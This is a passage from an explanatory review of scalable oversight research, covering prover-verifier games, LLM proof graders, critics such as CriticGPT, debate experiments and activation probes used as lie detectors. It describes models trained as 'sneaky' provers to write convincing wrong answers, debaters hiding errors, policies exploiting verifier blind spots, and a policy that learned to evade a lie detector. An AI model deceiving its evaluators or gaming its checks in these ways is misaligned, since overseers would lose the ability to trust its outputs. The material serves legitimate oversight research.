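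The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed function from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. The prover's reward must always be higher for a solution that suits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, it must be higher for more convincing ones. The proof also relies on the verifier making no errors at the equilibrium.

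Several of these assumptions fail in practice. Language models generate text partly at random and can't represent every possible function. A small verifier may be unable to classify every solution correctly, however long it trains. Training also isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

The reward that worked best also violates the theorem's conditions. It compares each solution's verifier score with the batch average. A solution that scores below average gets −1, whether its answer is right or wrong. A solution that scores above average gets the difference between its score and the average if its answer suits the role, and minus that difference if it doesn't. In the helpful role, a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average therefore gets −0.5, which is better than the −1 for a right solution that scores below average.

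A reward closer to the theory, with a fixed penalty for any answer that didn't suit the prover's role, worked worse. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slow to learn to make them convincing, and the two roles developed different styles. A very small model could tell them apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier also learned to tell the roles apart by style, and so learned little about errors.

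### Robustness, legibility and lost accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers to attack them, using three different rewards. After the initial round, verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size resisted all three attacks for at least 8,000 training steps. Those a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. Sneaky provers generally needed more steps to succeed in later rounds, so the verifiers did become harder to fool. But the test covered only three kinds of attack, so it doesn't show that the verifiers would resist every possible prover.

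When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive text. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a prover of similar ability can more easily predict its mistakes. The researchers didn't rule out poor settings as the cause in either case.

They also measured legibility, or how easily an evaluator can check whether an answer is correct. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so they couldn't score well by approving more solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements after excluding four people who did no better than chance.

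Rewarding only correct answers made the solutions harder to judge. A prover trained this way began to solve each question in several ways, and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended with the right number. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. But people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the game went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover got many more problems right.

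Sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge in a pilot with only 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. The contractors may have learned or got tired during that time, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. Still, errors like the one in the paint problem are probably harder to spot than a digression about lemonade. The same network plays both roles, so the game also produces a model that can write convincing wrong solutions when prompted to.

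The pilot also tested a simpler scheme without roles, in which the prover maximised the verifier's score and the verifier retrained on the results. This resembles ordinary RLHF with a regularly updated reward model, except that the labels are always right. Overoptimisation generally started later with each round, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly.

OpenAI says that training the helpful prover for legibility improved its accuracy about half as much as rewarding correctness alone did. This loss is known as the legibility tax, and a later paper puts it at 20 percentage points, with 60% of problems right instead of 80%.

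The method also requires a known answer to every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues tested it on one set of easy problems, where a solution counts as wrong if it ends in the wrong number. They hope legible writing will carry over to subjects without answer keys, but they didn't test this.

### Separating solving from explaining

The legibility tax may arise because the helpful prover has to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) split this work between two models. They first trained a solver to get the right answer, then left it unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer, whether right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and has to write a convincing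 solution that reaches a different one.

The solver, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, got 57.0% of the test problems right. After translation, accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a version of the original game that Kim and Lee ran themselves. They caution that their version did not let the prover reason before writing the solution, which may account for much of the difference.

Accuracy unsurprisingly survived, since the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. How the translator treats the 43% of answers that are wrong matters more. In Kim and Lee's theoretical version of the game, a faithful translator gets more reward for making a wrong answer convincing. They reversed this in the actual training, so a convincing translation of a wrong answer loses reward, but that again requires the answer key. The translations became shorter and better structured, but Kim and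 Lee ran no human study, so we don't know whether people would find the wrong ones easier to catch.

### Graders of written proofs

An answer key is not enough to grade mathematical proofs. Many problems ask only for a proof, with no final answer to check, and when there is one, a model can reach it through invalid reasoning. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found that requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

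Their collection has 5,062 proofs by six language models, mostly for high-school competition problems. Thirteen people with mathematical olympiad experience marked each proof as correct or incorrect. The models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114.

Two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had marked. If their mistakes are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of a test set of 292 proofs, or 90.8% when it took a majority vote over five attempts. Giving it an official solution made no real difference. Only 36% of the proofs were correct. Even if all of GPT-5's mistakes on single attempts came from accepting flawed proofs, its false positive rate would be 10.7/64, or about 17%. GPT-4.1 was right 61.4% of the time, below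 the 64% that a judge would get by rejecting every proof.

Most models were worse at judging their own proofs. o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with 83.1% of all the proofs in the test set. This matters because developers often have a model check its own work.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used harder proofs and stronger provers. Specialists spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct and properly justified.

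Pandit and colleagues give each verifier two summary scores, from which we can calculate its false positive rate. Let T be the share of correct solutions it accepts and N the share of flawed solutions it rejects. Their balanced accuracy, m, is the ordinary average of T and N, and their balanced F1 score, h, is the harmonic average, 2TN/(T + N). It follows that T + N = 2m and TN = mh, so the two rates are

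m ± √(m(m − h)).

GPT-4.1's rates of accepting correct solutions and rejecting flawed ones have a mean of 58.94% and a harmonic mean of 33.55%, so one rate is 97.6% and the other is 20.3%. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers accept almost everything, so 20.3% must be the share of flawed solutions that GPT-4.1 rejected. For the strongest verifiers, the two rates are close and we can't tell which is which, so the table gives the higher of the two possible false positive rates.

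| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | At most 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.9% | At most 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.0% | 84% |

Claude Sonnet 4 accepted two in five flawed solutions, which a developer might not guess from its balanced accuracy of 78%.

Many of the errors that verifiers accepted were gaps in the argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that an equation held everywhere but showed it only at a single point, and an open model from ByteDance marked the step as correct. Stronger models' errors were also harder to catch. All three models that wrote the solutions were best at finding errors in those by Claude Sonnet 4, which was the weakest of the three at math.

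These verifiers are from 2025, and newer ones should be better, but studies from 2026 still find large gaps. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from a US olympiad and had two experts and 20 models grade them from 0 to 7. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no model agreed with the experts that closely. The solutions covered only six problems, so the exact ranking of the models means little, and even the experts gave the same grade only 58% of the time.

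Graders can also accept a false claim in the question. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a university-level exercise in which models had to prove a false statement. Some models invented an algebraic property to make the proof work, and nearly every leading LLM judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. On another exercise, where half of the statement was false, judges deducted marks from models that found a counterexample. This resembles the sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues found in reward models, except that the judges agreed with the exercise instead of a user.

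Graders also reject correct answers. *LemmaBench* (2026) found that LLM judges tend to reject research-level proofs for imprecisions that a human would ignore. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary LLM verifiers missed the flaws in invalid proofs and objected to several valid ones. A system that checked every step separately, and confirmed each flaw before reporting it, caught the errors in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a system that caught only three-quarters of such errors would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 10.

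### Checking the verifier's complaints

Running a verifier several times doesn't always help. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts barely improved on a single one, though letting the model reason for longer did help. If each attempt has a 20% chance of catching a subtle error, at least one of 16 independent attempts will catch it 97% of the time, but a majority almost never will. Rejecting a proof when any single attempt faults it would catch more errors, but would also reject more valid proofs. If each attempt wrongly faults a valid proof 5% of the time, at least one of the 16 will do so about 56% of the time.

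One solution is to check whether the faults a verifier reports are real. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built this check into the training of both a verifier and a policy that writes proofs. They started with 17,503 competition problems and had experts score a sample of a model's proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier listed a proof's faults and then scored it, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

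Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 gets full marks even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. (Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in judges trained only on verdicts.) Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's criticisms, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault could cancel the reward for a correct score.

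The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate. But the meta-verifier that gave these ratings had also supplied the reward, so the rise was expected and doesn't by itself show that the criticisms had become more truthful.

The policy, which Shao and colleagues call the generator, writes a proof and then an assessment of it. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward is

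0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment).

The accuracy term is high if the policy's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves the policy's list of faults. When the verifier gives a proof 0, the policy's reward is 0 if it rated the proof perfect and up to 0.24 if its self-assessment identifies the faults. When the verifier accepts the proof and the self-assessment matches, the reward is 1.

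However, this rewards the policy for agreeing with the verifier, which is honest only when the verifier is right. Suppose the policy can detect that its proof is fatally flawed, but the verifier will accept the proof with probability p and otherwise give it 0. Suppose also that the meta-verifier approves any self-assessment that matches the verifier's score. Claiming success then has an expected reward of p, while admitting the flaw has an expected reward of 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), which is lower whenever p is above one half. The reward therefore favors admitting only the errors that the verifier usually catches.

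As the policy improves, its errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. At first, experts labelled new proofs with help from the verifier. Later, Shao and colleagues automated the process. The verifier reviews each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every complaint by majority vote. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no complaint is confirmed, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases are dropped or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

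Repeated checking usually catches errors that the verifier notices only occasionally. If it has a 5% chance of noticing an error on each attempt, all 64 independent attempts will miss it less than 4% of the time. But if the verifier never notices the error, more attempts don't help. The proof is then labelled correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

The competition results suggest that such blind spots were not a serious problem on these proofs. For each problem, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticisms to write better versions, repeating this for up to 16 rounds. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proof. The system fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 Chinese olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120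 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

This is a hard test for a verifier, because the system repeatedly revised its proofs to pass the verifier's checks, much like best-of-n with a large n. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and experts accepted them too. On the unsolved problems, the system usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. So the search didn't produce many wrong proofs that fooled the verifier, at least on these 24 competition problems. Research problems are harder to check, because they have no model solution and an expert may need weeks to find an error.

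### What a formal proof leaves open

When a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Confident wording, length and layout don't affect the result. If the reward depends on passing this check, a policy can't earn it with an invalid proof unless the checker has a bug.

A proof that passes a formal checker can still prove the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly requires only that a number be odd. The proof then takes one line, because any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), and both parts are odd. The proof checker will accept it. A person who knows what the conjecture says would have to read the definition to notice the mistake.

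Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a proof, so formalisation still helps a great deal. But research often involves concepts that no existing library defines, and each new definition can change the statement's meaning. If a policy writes the formal statements and also earns a reward for proving them, training may favour statements that are easy to prove.

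Formal proofs were also much harder for models to produce until recently. In mid-2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal and ordinary proofs on Putnam problems. The best formal model they considered solved less than 19%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the subset they evaluated. A private system that made many attempts and used feedback reached 50% with formal proofs.

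### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors.

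Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. For the rest, mathematicians have to read the argument.

Problems appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit had found the problems.

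Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody has had time to referee the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read, which makes their errors harder to find. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof could show that such a result is true without making it easier to understand. OpenAI had people edit at least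 one manuscript, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Knowing how many attempts failed would help readers judge the unformalised proofs. Suppose the model wrote a proof for each of the 4,000 problems and got 350 right. A screening process that accepted every correct proof and only 1% of the flawed ones would let through about 37 flawed proofs, roughly one in ten of all the proofs published.

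## Do critiques and debate help the evaluator find the truth?

Critiques and debate often help an evaluator who lacks information, as long as the evaluator can check the evidence presented. In one large experiment, people who hadn't read a story answered hard questions about it correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The benefit is smaller and less reliable when the evaluator has the information but lacks the skill to use it. There is less evidence on what happens once developers train the critics or debaters to win.

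Critiques and debate both show the evaluator an argument against an answer as well as the answer. A critique points out an answer's faults. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and try to refute each other, and a judge chooses between them. In the first section's example, the question was about a long document, and 60 of 100 raters preferred a fluent wrong answer. If a critic quoted the line that contradicts that answer, the raters could check that line instead of the whole document.

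### Is a flaw easier to expose than to hide?

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed training models by having two of them argue in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, both models do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The claim is plausible for errors like the one in OpenAI's paint problem, where a sneaky prover gave 1,150/400 as 3.25. The prover had to make a whole solution look right, while a critic would only have to point to that one division.

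There is some evidence that arguing for the truth makes a debater more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed, though a model's beliefs can be wrong. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders had a significant advantage when arguing for the truth, but language models didn't. The models were more persuasive than the humans overall, so the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as persuaders improve.

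Critiques and debate can't help the evaluator on every question. A critic can't expose a flaw it doesn't know about, and two similar models may share a misconception. The judge may also be unable to tell a sound objection from an invented one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, points out that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the right answer.

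A debater can also hide an error where neither side can find it, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of the 100 claims is false. The opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but it can't say which claim is false, because nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. The paper proposes having the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The opponent could give each claim 99%, which implies that about one of the 100 is false, and it wouldn't have to identify which one.

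### Real faults and invented ones

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. They then asked evaluators to list every fault they could find in a summary, with or without eight critiques from the model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, with a flaw the writer had tried to make hard to detect. The last three rows below cover these summaries.

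| | Without critiques | With critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written summaries in which evaluators found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques clearly helped, but evaluators still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Evaluators also made more criticisms, and the share that were valid barely changed, so the number of invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

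Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise their own work improved faster. The models still seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't explain in their critiques, and there was no clear sign that this gap was closing.

Imitating human critics limits how good a critic can become, so McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer programs. But raters may reward critiques that merely sound perceptive. To reduce this risk, the researchers had contractors insert a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, and describe the bug. The same contractors then ranked critiques of the program, so they knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without these inserted bugs did much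 worse in automated tests.

Contractors also reviewed programs themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. That comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because it had been trained mostly on bugs of this kind. On programs with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

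Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but also included more trivial complaints and imaginary bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one whose reward-model score, plus a bonus for each passage it criticised, was highest. They don't know which balance is best for labelling. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic reports a serious bug in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. Then 18 of its 26 warnings are false, and a rater who believed them all would mark down more good programs than bad ones. The critic is much more useful to a rater who can dismiss false warnings. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, though still more than contractors working without it.

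CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and those contractors had read the criticism.

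In an experiment on competition programming, critiques didn't significantly help contractors pick the correct solution. The contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose without running any code. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but had used only one critique per solution, and they suspect that this imbalance is why the critiques didn't help. A policy in training has a similar advantage over the critic, since it can try many wrong answers until the critic misses the error in one. However, the experiment used an early critic, and a stronger one might have found the bugs.

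### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Early debate experiments found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave people one argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

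Later experiments allowed longer exchanges and marked quotations that matched the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used QuALITY, the reading test from Wen and colleagues' study. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations.

For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The researchers describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the judge hears only from a model that may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a similar position to the judge.

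*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on the same kind of question. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, and a preference model picked the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
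| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo debaters, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo debaters, LLM judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

GPT-4 consultants did surprisingly little harm in Michael and colleagues' experiment because they were bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. If future models lie as well as people do, judges who rely on a model consultant should make more mistakes.

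Judges also made mistakes for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, they failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, while in 46% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. More skilled debaters would overlook less evidence, but they would also lie more skilfully when arguing for the wrong answer. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the 19 participants included six of the researchers, and the consultancies began about four months after the debates.

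The confidence of Khan and colleagues' judges was also a useful guide to whether they were right. In debates without questions from the judge, discarding judgements with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. A developer could train a policy only on the confident judgements, but it would then get no feedback on the hardest questions.

The verified quotations matter a great deal because, as Khan and colleagues say, a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a version of the story. Wen and colleagues' policy learned to support wrong answers with made-up evidence, which a tool that checks quotations against the story would have marked as unverified. A debater can still quote selectively, but its opponent can quote the missing lines.

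### Debates when the judge only lacks skill

A judge may lack information because the text is hidden, or may have all the information and still be unable to work out the answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater or consultant, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

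When only the debaters could see an article, judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help, except for the weakest judge, which did no better with debate than with no help. Every judge did best when it read the article itself. Giving a scorer the source, when possible, is therefore better than holding a debate.

On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where no text was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but often didn't beat the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge did worse with a debate, as did the judge that was the same model as the debaters. Consultancy is easy to beat because the researchers make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time.

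Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the model choose which answer to defend. On questions without a hidden text, it chose correctly 84% of the time. In consultancy, judges found the model about equally convincing when it had chosen the right answer and when it had chosen the wrong one. Compared with consultancy, judges in debate agreed with the model slightly less often when it was right but were much better at noticing when it was wrong.

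Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose that in consultancy a judge accepts 90% of the model's choices, whether right or wrong, and that in debate the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If the model chooses correctly 84% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 77% in consultancy and 75% in debate. But the false positive rate falls from 90% to 50% in debate, so the policy gets much less reward for its mistakes.

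### Human judges and newer models since 2025

People often have an opinion about a real-world claim before they judge it, unlike judges who are reading about a fictional story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19. The judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, about as often as GPT-4o as the judge (69.8%). Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy for every type of judge, human or model.

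*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments using questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. However, the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so it is no evidence of transfer. When weaker language models were the judges, results ranged from significant improvements to declines.

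A weak judge may do better if the two models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% compared with debate, but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. A judge who relies on consensus also has little protection when both models are wrong.

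Other kinds of help can make people rely too much on the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model got wrong. One kind of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not significant, and people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

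Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar problem when people checked facts with help from a model. People trusted the model too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. A critic that points to evidence may therefore be safer than one that also gives a verdict.

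### Training critics and debaters to win

When Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the selection improved arguments for right answers more than arguments for wrong ones. But more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters, and choosing the best of four arguments didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy.

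Choosing between arguments is only a rough substitute for training a model to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a model to win debates. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with this model than with one trained only to imitate examples. Training consultants to be persuasive brought no such improvement.

However, most of the gain seems to come from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters rebutted each other poorly or the judges didn't benefit from the rebuttals.

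Developers can sometimes avoid rewarding persuasion. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a critic when its comments helped another model correct its code. The critic gets no reward for inventing a bug unless the comment leads to a better program. The trained critics significantly raised the share of programs that passed their tests, but the method needs a way to tell whether the revised answer is right.

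For questions without such a check, the evidence is still thin. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate as a way to label answers with rewards and found that it helped judges weaker than the models they were judging. But McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on labels made with CriticGPT's help, because a full comparison was too expensive, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels. The debaters in Khan's and Kenton's experiments had also been through RLHF that encourages honesty, so they may have been worse at lying than models trained purely to win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced models might work together to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other, in which case neither would point out the other's errors.

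## Can the scorer use what the answering model itself knows?

The scorer can use what the answering model knows to some extent. A language model's internal activity sometimes indicates that an answer is false even when the text doesn't, and researchers have used that signal to train models to be more honest and to correct false claims. The signal is more reliable for lies, where the model has the right information but writes something else, than for sincere errors, where the model's internal information is also wrong. Training on such a signal can also backfire. In one experiment, a policy trained with a lie detector that missed 43% of lies lied in 93% of its replies.

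### Information that doesn't reach the text

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe reads these numbers and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement is false. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score

z = w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the probe to labelled examples. Reward models also add a small layer to a language model, but their training usually changes the rest of the network too. A probe leaves the network as it is, so it mostly picks up information that the model already represents.

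Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models represent more facts than they express. They asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They compared how often different scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one. A linear probe beat the models' own output probabilities by a relative 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Some of the gap may exist because the probe was trained on about 2,000 similar questions and the other scores weren't.

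For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe as a reward wouldn't help much on these questions, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model produces.

A probe may be better at detecting dishonesty than honest mistakes. If an assistant reads an error message and then reports success, the truth is in its input, so a probe may detect the conflict. But an assistant that has learned the wrong date for a battle may have no internal sign that anything is wrong, which may be why Wen and colleagues' probe failed.

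For factual questions, the internal signals that Yona and colleagues review separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The researchers simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence signal has an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%.

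### Training with a lie detector

Lies are easier to detect, but a policy may learn to tell the lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when this happens. They built a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app's assistant has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if it contradicts information the model already has, so the experiment doesn't cover sincere errors.

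Their detector, a linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained on 5% of the data. It separated lies from truthful replies with an AUC of 0.993. It caught about 68% of lies when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of truthful replies, and about 91% when set to wrongly flag 1%.

The detector's job was to help label the rest of the data. Cundy and Gleave imagined cheap raters who prefer a lie unless someone points it out, and expensive raters who review whatever the detector flags. They gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, then used the Bradley–Terry formula to simulate the raters' choices. An undetected lie beats the truth with probability 1/(1 + exp(1 − 2)), or about 73%. A detected lie beats it with probability 1/(1 + exp(1 + 1)), or about 12%. (The paper gives about 5% for the second figure, which is what the formula gives for a detected lie against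 an undetected one.)

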